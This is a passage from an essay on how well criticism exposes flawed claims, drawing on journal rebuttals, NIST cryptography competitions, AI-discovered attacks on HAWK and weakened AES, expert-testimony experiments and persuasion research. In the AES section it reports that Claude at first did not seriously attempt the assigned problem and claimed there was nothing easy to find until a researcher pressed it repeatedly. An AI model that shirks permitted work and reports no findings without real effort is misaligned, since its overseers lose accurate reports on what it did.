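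Someone who finds a flaw after publication still has to get the criticism into print. The statistician Andrew Gelman describes trying to do this in *It's Too Hard to Publish Criticisms and Obtain Data for Replication*, a column for the magazine *Chance*. A paper in the *American Sociological Review* had argued that the more parents pay towards college, the lower their child's grades. Gelman noticed that its main analysis left out students who had dropped out. Students with poor grades may quit if they are paying for themselves and stay if their parents are paying, which would produce the same pattern even if parental money had no effect on effort.

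Gelman sent the journal a short comment. None of its three reviewers disputed the merits of his criticism, but the editors rejected the comment because it was not in the top 10% of submissions. Gelman agreed that it wasn't, but objected that a journal with this rule will leave known errors uncorrected. He is fairly sure that the same comment from a referee before publication would have forced a serious revision.

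A high bar for criticism lowers f, the false refutation rate, by keeping out bad objections. But in this case it kept out an objection that the journal's own reviewers accepted.

Gelman also wanted to reanalyse the data, but the application took months, and the student helping him graduated before the data arrived. In another case he describes, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff took more than two years to share the data that let others find mistakes in their influential paper on government debt.

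Even after a correction is published, a reader who doesn't check the data can be left seeing an unresolved dispute. Gelman describes two psychologists who misaligned their data and eventually published an erratum that called the misalignment "possible" and the corrected figures a supplementary analysis. Their critics published a comment on the erratum. The psychologists replied that nobody had offered irrefutable proof of an error and that they stood by their original findings.

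Many experts never try to rebut flawed work. A post on the blog Southern Fried Science describes one paper as deeply flawed and reports that the vast majority of scientists able to address the flaws decided not to respond. The suggested reasons include that they were busy with paid work, that a rebuttal would add to the paper's citation count, and that hardly anyone reads scientific papers anyway.

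Banobi and colleagues (2011) followed seven fisheries papers from *Nature* and *Science* that other scientists had rebutted. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), the seven papers had received 2,982 citations and their 24 rebuttals had received 323. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011) reports that only 5% of the citations to the original papers were critical, and that the papers were cited just as often after the rebuttals as before. Banobi and colleagues also had to add a category they had not expected, for authors who cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the paper it attacked.

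Seven papers from one field is a small sample, and a rebuttal can be wrong. Chen and colleagues studied far more papers and used a control group. They matched each criticised paper with an uncriticised one from the same journal, field and period that had almost the same number of citations, then compared how the two papers' citations grew over the three years after the critical letter appeared. Citation growth did not differ significantly in *Nature*, *Science*, PNAS or *Physical Review Letters*. In the other *Physical Review* journals, the criticised papers did very slightly better. Researchers whose papers were criticised published as much afterwards as comparable researchers did, and their later work had about the same impact.

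Chen and colleagues think it more likely that most readers never saw the letters than that they read them and were unconvinced. For the general journals, only about 10% of the papers that cite a criticised paper in the first years after a letter also cite the letter. For the physics journals, the share is about 15%. Both shares then decline. The researchers who do cite the letter tend to work on topics closer to the criticised paper. Replies from the original authors get even less attention than the letters, so good replies are unlikely to have resolved everyone's doubts.

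These figures give a rough upper limit on s for someone who knows a result only through later papers that cite it. If every flawed paper drew a letter that correctly identified the flaw, and the reader heard of the letter 15% of the time, s would be 0.15. The likelihood ratio then couldn't exceed 1.18, which would raise the reader's confidence in the result from 50% to at most 54%. The true value of s must be much lower, since most flawed papers draw no letter at all.

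A specialist who follows the letters has a much higher s. Banobi and colleagues give the example of a projection that the world's fish stocks would collapse by 2048, which drew 11 rebuttals. In 2009 its lead author and many of his critics published a consensus paper in which they instead expected rebuilding in five of ten well-studied ecosystems. Criticism had worked among the experts, but in 2010 a major news report still said that fish stocks would be eaten to extinction by 2050. It mentioned neither the rebuttals nor the consensus paper, so for its readers the original claim had survived.

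### Competitions in breaking things

Cryptographers design methods for encrypting or signing data, and their central claim is usually that nobody can break the method with a feasible amount of computing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen several of its standards by open competition. Schneier, who entered two of these competitions, compares them in *NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2022) to demolition derbies, because the participants spend years attacking one another's submissions, and each participant gains directly from finding a flaw in a rival's.

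In December 2025, a mathematician at NIST, which organises the review, asked cryptographers to keep trying to break the candidate signature schemes and to look for errors in their security proofs (Liu, 2025, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). NIST was seeking corrections before it had to make a decision, whereas the *American Sociological Review* had treated a correction as a weak research paper.

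The best numbers come from the competition that NIST opened in December 2016 for cryptographic methods that would withstand a quantum computer. NIST accepted 69 submissions as complete. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many of them researchers had broken by November 2023. He called a submission broken if its smallest proposed version was known to be easier to break than AES-128, the widely used cipher that NIST had set as the minimum standard. Where it was unclear how much computation an attack needed, he counted the submission as unbroken, so his figures are lower bounds.

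| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All complete submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Those still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Those NIST chose for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |

During the first round, which lasted about a year, critics exposed 21 of the 33 submissions now known to be flawed. This gives a rough real-world value for s of 0.64 and, if we ignore false refutations, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. Surviving the round raised a typical submission's chance of being sound from 52% to 75%. These figures are upper limits, because any break found after 2023 would mean that critics missed more flaws in the first round than Bernstein counted.

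A ratio of 2.75 is far better than any from a journal's letters page, but one in four survivors was still broken. Later rounds also missed flaws. NIST selected SIKE, an encryption method, for a fourth round. Within weeks, researchers published an attack that broke a version of it in about ten minutes on a single processor core.

NIST's own choices did surprisingly badly. Ten of the twelve submissions broken after the first round were among the 28 it had selected, and Bernstein calculates that someone picking at random would do that badly less than 1% of the time. He warns that the calculation treats each break as independent, when four of the selected submissions relied on the same kind of mathematics and were broken together. One explanation he suggests is that NIST favoured speed and faster systems are less secure. Another is that selection attracts attackers.

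Researchers have broken only two of the 20 survivors that NIST passed over. If the second explanation is right, these submissions may have a better record because researchers paid them less attention. Chen and colleagues similarly found that more attention to papers brought more criticism. A clean record should count for less in a submission that was eliminated in 2019 than in one that cryptographers kept attacking.

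False refutations happen in cryptography as well. Bernstein reports that NIST announced an attack on a submission called pqNTRUSign, then admitted that it had no concrete attack. He also reports that an outside list of the submissions still recorded the supposed vulnerability. More recent mistakes have been short-lived. In early August 2026, Daniel Simon published a quantum algorithm for a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Saarinen (2026) reports in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that by the middle of the month, three other researchers had shown that the algorithm doesn't work.

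Incentives are only part of the explanation. Refutations in cryptography are also unusually easy to recognise. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that when an attack runs in a few hours, its discoverers can send the code to anyone, who can then check that it recovers the secret keys. Gelman had no program that would make selection bias equally obvious to every sociologist. A journal that began rewarding its critics would probably get more criticism, but its readers would still struggle to judge that criticism.

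Parts of cryptography have the same problem. Saarinen notes that the full versions of some conference papers now run to 80 pages, including 50 pages of proofs in appendices that reviewers didn't have to read. Publication at such a conference is therefore weak evidence that the proofs are correct, even when people have tried hard to break the scheme itself.

### HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way of verifying that a message comes from its stated sender. Its designers, who included Léo Ducas of Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, entered it in a later NIST competition for additional signature schemes. On 14 May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* (2026) listed it among the schemes that advanced after an 18-month evaluation.

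On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's AI models, found the attack while working with a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. HAWK had already survived two years of expert review. Finding and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition on 29 July.

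In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas explains that people could still use HAWK securely after the attack, but not efficiently enough for it to compete with the alternatives. HAWK's designers had knowingly taken a risk by pushing for maximum efficiency.

According to the same article, researchers gain confidence in a scheme as it survives more attacks. HAWK shows why a count of failed attacks can mislead. Ducas recalls three or four earlier attacks that "came very close". Each would count as a criticism HAWK survived, but a near miss also suggests that a slightly better attempt might succeed. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one line of attack with a colleague, believes in hindsight that only one modest step was missing. Green says the successful attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and mostly extended well-known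 tools.

A person reached similar results later the same week, according to Leiden University. Ducas takes this as a sign that the final step is easier once you know where you are going. The person's success also suggests that the weakness in HAWK went unfound for two years less because people lacked the ability to find it than because few had spent serious time on that combination of ideas.

The public record was misleading in another way during its last month. On 25 June, four researchers published a paper conjecturing a much more damaging attack on HAWK. Their argument depended on several assumptions they had not tested, and they stated in the abstract that they were not claiming to have broken the scheme. Saarinen spent about two days using AI models to implement the attack, and its success rate in his experiments was far lower than the paper's argument required. He traced the problem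 to one of the assumptions and published his objection on 5 July. One of the four researchers, Cong Ling, later accepted that the assumption was invalid.

Anyone following the public record would have seen HAWK survive a serious challenge and might reasonably have trusted it more. But Anthropic had already sent its own attack to HAWK's designers in June, so for several weeks the public record included the failed attack but not the successful one. This was not improper, since researchers commonly warn designers privately so that the designers can check a result before it becomes public. But it means that the record lacks what Hahn and colleagues call epistemic closure, even in a field where researchers are eager to publish attacks.

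### When a new kind of critic arrives

Suppose a cryptographer believes that two years of expert review would expose 80% of flawed schemes. If reviewers never wrongly refute a sound scheme, surviving the review gives a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises her confidence that a scheme is sound from 50% to 83%. Then AI models start finding flaws in schemes that passed, and she concludes that expert review catches only half of flawed schemes. The ratio drops to 2 and her confidence to 67%, although the scheme hasn't changed, because a different kind of critic has shown her that she overestimated the review.

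A new critic can also restore confidence. If an AI model would expose 60% of the flaws that experts miss, and it examines the scheme and finds none, the ratio rises by a factor of 2.5 and her confidence returns to 83%. She can't carry over the old figure without this new test.

She can't judge how good the new critics are from HAWK alone, because Anthropic naturally reported its successes, and one success doesn't show how many attempts failed. Testing critics on a standard set of problems helps. The Hacker News (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks released in July 2026, on which five AI models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve schemes at full strength. These rates may not apply to schemes that have survived years of expert attack, which are presumably harder to break.

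Public scrutiny has also missed flaws in software. In April 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos AI could have major implications for DeFi* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Some had long gone unnoticed in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and core parts of Linux. All three have public source code, which is about as close as engineering gets to Mill's standing invitation to the whole world. Anyone could have looked for these flaws, and criminals and intelligence agencies had strong reasons to. Incentives evidently raise s only as far as the supply of skilled attention allows, and there is far more code than skilled people have time to read closely.

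AI may make that shortage worse, because checking a result can take longer than producing it. Anthropic says Mythos took one week to find a second result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Green finds that models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. If such claims multiply faster than the people who can check them, errors in the average claim are less likely to be exposed, even if critics are as skilled as before.

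The same models can do some of the checking, as Saarinen's did with the June paper on HAWK. Another remedy is to write a proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can verify every step. For a slip in the logic, s is then close to 1. Peter Scholze's Liquid Tensor Experiment did this for a very difficult proof. When asked in 2021 who understood the proof besides its authors, Scholze named the computer and the mathematician Johan Commelin. Green cautions that people must still check whether the theorem the computer verified is the one they meant to prove.

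### Records that held up

Many claims have survived strong criticism and seem to be correct. Bernstein found no known break for 36 of the 69 submissions he examined. Those 36 include Kyber and Dilithium, which NIST later turned into standards, and the attack on HAWK doesn't affect either of them.

AES has probably faced more scrutiny than almost any other encryption method since NIST adopted it in 2001. Green mentions substantial secret testing by the US National Security Agency in addition to the public attempts to break it. Mythos attacked a version that scrambles the data seven times, while the full cipher does so at least ten times. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one but still far from practical. As of July 2026, the full cipher had not been broken.

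The cipher's reputation nearly prevented the test. In the first runs, Claude didn't seriously attempt the problem and reported that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its kind. The Anthropic researcher had to tell Claude repeatedly to look for something new. If human cryptographers reason the same way, a long record of survival discourages serious attempts to break a cipher, and the later years of that record are weaker evidence of security than the early ones.

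Attacks on weakened versions partly make up for this. Besides reporting that nobody has broken AES, cryptographers report how many rounds of its scrambling an attack can break and how much computation it needs, so an outsider can see how much margin remains and how quickly it is shrinking. Classic McEliece, an encryption method that became an international standard in 2026, has a similar record. Saarinen's team recovered keys for some deliberately weak versions within minutes on a laptop, while most of the recent attacks he lists would need more than 2^256 operations against the real one. He also lists a newer attack that might do better, but says the evidence doesn't yet show whether it works.

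Few claims outside cryptography have a record like this, though some could. For example, the bridge engineer could build the suspect joint at half its proposed thickness, invite people to try to break it, and publish how much traffic it took to break.

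## Whether an outsider can tell a real rebuttal from a claimed one

Cryptographers can settle many disputes by running an attack, but the reader of the bridge thread has no such test. When the fatigue specialist and the engineer disagree about the weld, the reader has to choose between them without being able to check either claim. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. It goes back at least to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

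### Judging the experts instead of the argument

Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, whose truth a novice can't determine, and exoteric ones, whose truth a novice can. A figure for the stress on a weld is esoteric to most people, while a claim that page four of the report is missing is exoteric. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, and novices are also poorly equipped to judge whether the premises support the conclusion, so they can rarely judge the conclusion by following the argument for it.

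But Goldman thinks they can sometimes learn something from how the experts argue. Suppose the engineer offers an apparent rebuttal to everything the specialist says, while she offers none to his evidence. The reader can't tell whether his rebuttals are correct, but greater knowledge would explain the pattern, and the more knowledgeable expert is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. He insists that it means more than debating skill, and he says it is not a conclusive sign. He considers quick and smooth answers a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

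A reply to every objection is a stronger sign, but it is also easy to produce, because the replies only have to look like rebuttals to readers who can't check them. Suppose engineers with sound designs answer every objection 80% of the time and engineers with flawed designs do so 50% of the time. A full set of answers then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and raises a reader's confidence from 50% to 62%. If engineers with flawed designs notice that readers are counting replies and begin to answer every objection 75% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.07 and the reader's confidence rises by less than two percentage points. Careful experts may even look worse than careless ones, because a specialist who writes "I would have to test that" has left an objection unanswered.

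Goldman lists several other signs, including what other experts think. Counting experts helps only if they think at least partly for themselves. Suppose a colleague of the engineer would endorse his reply 80% of the time whether it was right or wrong. Her endorsement would then be no evidence that he is right, even if she is as reliable as he is. If she would instead endorse a right reply 80% of the time and a wrong one only 40% of the time, her endorsement would double the odds that he is right.

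A novice can also ask what each expert stands to gain. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap could be because companies pay for studies of their more promising drugs, but a reader who knows nothing about oncology can still use the funding source as evidence.

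Goldman places most hope in track records, because a statement that only experts can judge today may become one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right presumably has knowledge that the rest of us lack. Time will also show who was right about the weld, but too late for people who drive across the bridge before then. The engineer's older bridges are a better guide if they have similar welds and the reader can find out how they lasted.

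Later critics accept that these signs can help people choose between experts, but object that using them reliably also takes expertise. One of Goldman's examples supports the objection. He says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice would not be justified in siding with them, because creationists depend more heavily on the opinions of their leaders. But he assumes the novice knows about as much as most philosophers do about how each group forms its beliefs. Without that knowledge, the novice would see only that there were more creationists.

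Goldman was answering the philosopher John Hardwig, though, who had taken the fairly extreme view that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a layperson can lack those reasons and still have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than another's. His reply succeeds against Hardwig, and some track records take little expertise to check, such as whether an engineer's bridge is still standing. But the reply is less help to people who must decide on the spot. Goldman concedes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up the witnesses' track records.

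### Cross-examination and opposing experts

Jurors hear from expert witnesses because they lack the experts' knowledge, but they then have to evaluate what the experts say. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court considered how to protect jurors from bad science. Austin (2013) recounts in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* that the families of two children with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and offered eight experts who linked the drug to the defects. The lower courts ruled against the families because the experts' methods were not generally accepted among scientists.

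The Supreme Court rejected general acceptance as the sole test for admitting scientific evidence and told trial judges to assess for themselves whether the evidence was relevant and reliable. The Court expected cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to protect jurors from any bad science that judges let in. It was relying on criticism to expose flaws that jurors could not have found themselves.

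For this to work, lawyers have to find the flaws and jurors have to understand them. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent about thirty years testing whether they do, and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. In an experiment she published with Bradley McAuliff in 2000, judges read about a study of how seeing sexually suggestive material affected men's behaviour towards a woman at work, which an expert wanted to present in a sexual harassment case. The study was sound in some versions, while in others it had no control group, contained a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or let the experimenter's expectations influence the outcome. The study's quality did not affect whether judges would admit it.

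Lawyers who received the same materials did no better. Ninety-five percent said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, and they questioned the validity of the sound study as often as they questioned the flawed ones. A juror who watches such a lawyer attack a study therefore learns almost nothing about its validity, because the lawyer would have attacked a sound study too.

Mock jurors, people playing jurors in an experiment, missed many of the same flaws. They were also less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than elsewhere, according to Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*. This is probably because they assume a judge has already checked it. If so, jurors credit a study for passing a test that good and bad studies passed equally often in Kovera's experiments.

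Austin and Kovera (2015) found that mock jurors could recognise a missing control group when the cross-examining lawyer asked scientifically informed questions about it. But an earlier experiment by Kovera and colleagues found that cross-examination did not help jurors notice that a test didn't measure what it was meant to measure (poor construct validity).

Jacqueline Austin Chorn (formerly Austin) and Kovera (2019) tried again with 192 mock jurors and a psychologist who had tested a student's intelligence. They varied whether the test was highly reliable and whether the psychologist already expected a particular result. In the informed cross-examination, the psychologist explained these issues and applied them to her own test. When she had expected a result, she admitted that this bias could make the test invalid, since she had tested only children who school officials thought might need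 remedial classes. The jurors still didn't evaluate the testing any better. In Austin's dissertation, informed questions also failed to help jurors, whether a lawyer or a judge asked them.

Few refutations seem clearer than a witness conceding the point. The researchers acknowledge that their particular questions may have been ineffective, but they couldn't say what else a cross-examiner might have added.

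An opposing expert can explain a flaw directly. Levett and Kovera (2008) gave mock jurors a written trial transcript in which a defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. The prosecution called no expert, one who didn't discuss the defence expert's methods, or one who did. An opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of both experts and produced more guilty verdicts, whether or not the defence expert's research was sound and whether or not the opposing expert discussed its methods.

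The opposing expert raised both rates in the likelihood ratio, the chance of exposing bad science and the chance of falsely refuting good science. More bad science then fails in court, but good science fails just as often, so a study that survives is no more likely to be sound than before.

Experiments that measure only whether criticism reduces trust can't show whether people can tell deserved criticism from undeserved. In *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations*, Thompson and Scurich (2019) presented jurors at a county courthouse with a hypothetical case that rested on a forensic dentist's testimony. The jurors found him less credible after cross-examination about how subjective his interpretations were and whether irrelevant information might have biased them. This shows that the jurors responded to the questions, but not that they could tell good forensic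 work from bad. To test that, the experimenters would also have needed to put the same questions to a dentist who deserved to be believed.

In a larger experiment reported by CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett presented a mock robbery trial to 1,716 adults eligible for jury service. Their results suggest that a rebuttal expert can teach jurors about the limits of fingerprint evidence more effectively than cross-examination can. General scepticism may be appropriate here, because some of those limits apply to every fingerprint comparison, but it would be much less useful to a reader who has to decide which of two bridge engineers is right.

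Opposing experts did help jurors distinguish good research from bad in one experiment. Jones and Kovera (2015) had the opposing expert use a visual demonstration to show jurors how each flaw in the study undermined the first expert's conclusions. Jurors seem to have needed to see this connection, since Levett and Kovera's opposing expert had also discussed the flaws but had not helped jurors tell good research from bad.

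### Readers who already have an opinion

Mock jurors usually have no stake in the verdict, but readers of a public argument often want one side to win. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments on the effect of such preferences, which Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann published in *Cognition*. Participants rated how true they found eight political claims, such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", and then rated the quality of an argument about each one. The good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones had faults such as restating the claim or appealing to its popularity.

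People rated the good arguments higher, but in the first experiment, whether they agreed with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as whether it was good. In the second experiment, half of the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs instead of after, and the results were the same.

The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. For each topic, the left-wing and right-wing versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect among 840 British adults who read arguments about immigration.

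In a smaller study, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) asked 112 Americans to rate arguments on a six-point scale (*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*). Participants rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones. Each additional point of belief in the conclusion, on a seven-point scale, added about 0.20 to the rating, so the strongest believers rated an argument about 1.2 points higher than the strongest disbelievers did.

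These averages allow a rough estimate of how a refutation would fare. Suppose a committed supporter of the bridge reads a good argument against it and then a self-contradictory reply. The refutation gains 0.68 points for quality but loses 1.2 because the reader dislikes its conclusion, so the bad reply scores about half a point higher. For a mild supporter, one step from neutral, the penalty is only 0.4, so the refutation scores higher. This estimate assumes that people judge arguments about a bridge as they judge arguments about abortion and gun control, where feelings are much stronger, and that the result for this one pair of arguments would match the average.

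The three-to-one figure depends on how bad the bad arguments were, and much worse ones would presumably have made quality matter more. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues also found no sign that belief changed the gap between the ratings of good and bad arguments. People with strong opinions seemed to notice quality about as well as everyone else, and then added or subtracted points depending on whether they agreed with the conclusion.

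Some of that adjustment may be reasonable. As the same researchers point out, Hahn and Oaksford's Bayesian account of argument also gives prior belief a substantial role. If someone offers you a proof that 7 is an even number, it is reasonable to suspect the proof before you find the mistake. But the participants were supposed to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion. A reader who can't judge that separately from whether the conclusion is true is likely to miss a correct refutation of something they believe.

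### When good arguments win

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber take a more optimistic view of human reasoning in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). They propose that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade one another and avoid being misled. People who rely on what others tell them need to filter it, partly by judging the speaker's competence and goodwill and partly by checking whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker the listener doesn't trust can still persuade them by starting from premises they accept and showing that rejecting the conclusion would be inconsistent.

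This predicts that people should be better at judging other people's arguments than at producing their own. Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), describes people as biased and lazy when they produce arguments, because they look for support for their own side and wait to see which objections come up. He expects them to be demanding but objective when they evaluate someone else's argument, especially one they disagree with. He cites experiments showing that even three-year-olds have some of this ability. The children tended to believe a character who said the dog went a certain way because he had seen it go, rather than one who said it went that way because it went in that direction.

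Mercier illustrates the weakness of solitary reasoning with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, then find reasons to support that answer. The correct answer is 5 cents. Anyone who doubts this can add up the prices. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

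Groups can do far better than individuals on such problems. The Wilson Quarterly (2011), summarising Mercier and Sperber's article, describes a study in which people got about 10% of the answers to a hard logic test right on their own and 80% right in groups. If each person had a 10% chance of solving a problem alone, a group of six would have only a 47% chance of including someone who could. So discussion must have done more than spread answers that a member already had. Members presumably criticised one another's wrong answers until someone found the right one.

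Mercier's optimism is compatible with much of what Deans-Browne and Singmann found. He accepts that people may recognise a good argument and still reject its conclusion because of their prior beliefs. He also expects the best results when people who disagree can answer each other. Someone who receives an inconclusive argument and can't reply to its author tends to think of counterarguments, and may end up more convinced of their original view. The participants in the political experiments couldn't question anybody, and most readers of a bridge thread can't either.

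But his claim that evaluators are objective looks too strong. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, asked 152 people to rate 75-word arguments. Some argued for their conclusion, then against it, then for it again. Participants rated these inconsistent arguments below good ones but above arguments that relied on a famous person's support. They were sensible to give a politician's endorsement little weight, but the fact that they were fairly tolerant of inconsistency is less reassuring, since checking for it is supposed to be one of our main defences against being misled.

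### Whether the listener can check the decisive step

The successes seem to differ from the failures in whether listeners can check the step that decides the dispute. In the bat and ball puzzle, that step is a sum. One person who sees it can convince the others without any reputation for mathematics, and even people confident in the wrong answer give it up once they do the addition. Political arguments rarely have such a step. A reader can understand every sentence of an argument about abortion or gun control and still have no way to show an opponent that the conclusion is wrong.

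The jury experiments mostly fit this pattern. If a study reports how men behaved after seeing sexual material but includes no men who didn't see any, a juror can notice that the comparison is missing. Chorn and Kovera suggest that ordinary people are probably more familiar with control groups than with the concepts behind the other flaws they tested. But a juror who hears that an intelligence test has mediocre reliability must rely on the experts to say how much reliability a test needs. The evidence is thin, since only two experiments had shown that cross-examination helped jurors with control groups, but the visual demonstration supports the same conclusion.

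Listeners may be unable to check a step in an argument even when it is put in plain language. Every juror knew the words the psychologist used when she admitted that her expectations could have biased her results. But the jurors may not have known how much such a bias could change an intelligence score, so they may not have been able to tell whether her admission mattered.

The fatigue specialist could try to give her readers a step they can check. She might quote the limit that the engineer's own source gives for this kind of joint and show that his figure is higher. Readers would still have to trust that the limit applies, but they could look up the quotation and compare the two numbers, which they couldn't do if she only said, "This weld has an inadequate fatigue category." The verified quotations in Michael and colleagues' debates served a similar purpose.

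The engineer can do the same thing dishonestly. Suppose the specialist has added up a column of traffic figures wrongly, but the mistake makes no difference to the weld. He posts the correct total and invites everyone to check it, and they find that he is right. This is a real rebuttal of something she said, but most of his readers can't tell that the bridge doesn't depend on the total.

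## What announcing a rebuttal or a victory does to an audience

After posting the correct traffic total, the engineer adds, "I have now answered every objection." This sentence gives no engineering information, so if it changes anyone's mind, the change comes from the announcement alone. The best way to measure that effect would be to show two groups the same exchange, include the sentence for only one group, and compare how much each group trusts the bridge.

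Even a modest effect would matter, because readers who believe the announcement are less likely to recognise a good criticism. Suppose again that a specialist is certain to publish the flaw and readers have a 0.5 chance of seeing that she is right, which gives the design's survival a likelihood ratio of 1.96. If the announcement lowers that chance to 0.4, the ratio falls to 1.63. Survival is then weaker evidence because flawed designs survive more often, even though readers feel more confident.

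### Stating the conclusion and answering objections

Some persuasion experiments come close to this comparison by testing two versions of a message that differ only in whether the speaker states the overall conclusion. In one, public service announcements about AIDS either did or didn't tell viewers to use condoms. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe summarises 17 such studies. Stating the conclusion made messages more persuasive, with an average effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. If half of all readers are persuaded, that means the message persuades roughly 55% of those who see the conclusion and 45% of those who don't.

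The persuasive effect of stating a conclusion was no smaller among better-educated people or people who initially disagreed. A stated conclusion may help simply by making clear what the speaker wants, which is different from claiming victory. But the effect shows that one sentence can win people over without adding an argument.

An engineer who claims to have answered the objections usually has to mention them. O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, compared messages that discuss opposing arguments with messages that ignore them. Across 42 studies, messages that tried to refute the opposing arguments were more persuasive than those that ignored them, with a correlation of 0.08, or about 54% persuaded against 46% on the same assumption as before. Across 65 other comparisons, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without attacking them were slightly less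 persuasive than those that ignored them, with a correlation of −0.05. Allen and colleagues tested all three types with 17 messages in *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990) and found the same order.

O'Keefe finds this encouraging, because people who accept the duty to defend their views against objections also tend to be more persuasive. But these comparisons measure whether attempted refutations persuade people, without separating correct ones from incorrect ones. If readers can't tell the difference, an engineer with a bad weld gains as much from replying to criticism as one with a good weld.

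Hass and Linder (1972), in *Counterargument availability and the effects of message structure on persuasion*, distinguished adequate refutations from inadequate ones, though partly by accident. They expected that acknowledging counterarguments early in a message would make it more persuasive to students who knew someone was about to try to persuade them, but in their first experiment, with 84 students, it made the message less persuasive. After a second experiment, with 134 students, they attributed this to the passage meant to acknowledge the counterarguments, which they decided was really an inadequate refutation. Their results suggest that a poor reply to counterarguments can make people more resistant to a message, even though a good reply or a plain acknowledgement may make it more persuasive.

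That should worry an engineer whose readers know about welds. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because the students seem to have resisted the poor reply with counterarguments they already had. In a third experiment, with 150 students, Hass and Linder gave some of them counterarguments on an unfamiliar issue. Those students were most persuaded when the message acknowledged the counterarguments at the start, while students without counterarguments were least persuaded by that version. A reader who knows nothing about metal fatigue is like the second group and has nothing to compare the engineer's reply with.

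O'Keefe reports that people who think harder about a message respond more to the quality of its arguments, so a speaker with poor arguments has reason to discourage close reading. Announcing that the argument is over could do this by leading busy readers to stop reading. If so, the announcement would help the engineer with the bad weld more than the engineer with the good one.

Earlier refutations can also protect a claim against later criticism. McGuire (1961) studied beliefs that people hold confidently but have rarely had to defend. Giving people more arguments for such a belief did little to help them resist a later attack, but showing them attacks along with refutations helped considerably. This is useful when the belief is true. But an engineer could use the same method by answering five weak objections before the fatigue specialist arrives, which might make it easier for readers to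 dismiss her.

### When someone else declares the winner

Audiences also hear verdicts from commentators. On 6 October 1976, in his second televised debate with Jimmy Carter, President Gerald Ford said there was no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe. Cheney (1977), who was Ford's chief of staff, describes the reaction from inside the White House in *The 1976 Presidential Debates*.

In Spokane, the campaign had given a panel of uncommitted voters dials to turn towards 0 when they felt closer to Carter and towards 100 when they felt closer to Ford. The average reading ranged from 29 to 64 during the debate, but stayed between 44 and 48 while Ford was talking about Eastern Europe. Pollsters also telephoned 101 people that night. They thought Ford had done the better job by nine points, and none of them mentioned Eastern Europe as something he had handled badly. By the next night, after heavy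 press coverage, Carter had a substantial lead, and 20% of the 121 people interviewed then mentioned the remark.

The nine-point lead could easily have been chance, since it came from only 101 people, all in the West. The change in what people mentioned is much harder to explain by chance. If a fifth of viewers had noticed the mistake themselves, the probability that none of the 101 would mention it would be less than one in a billion. Cheney adds that one of the pollsters, Frederick Steeper, corrected for the regional difference and still found that Ford lost a lot of ground during the day.

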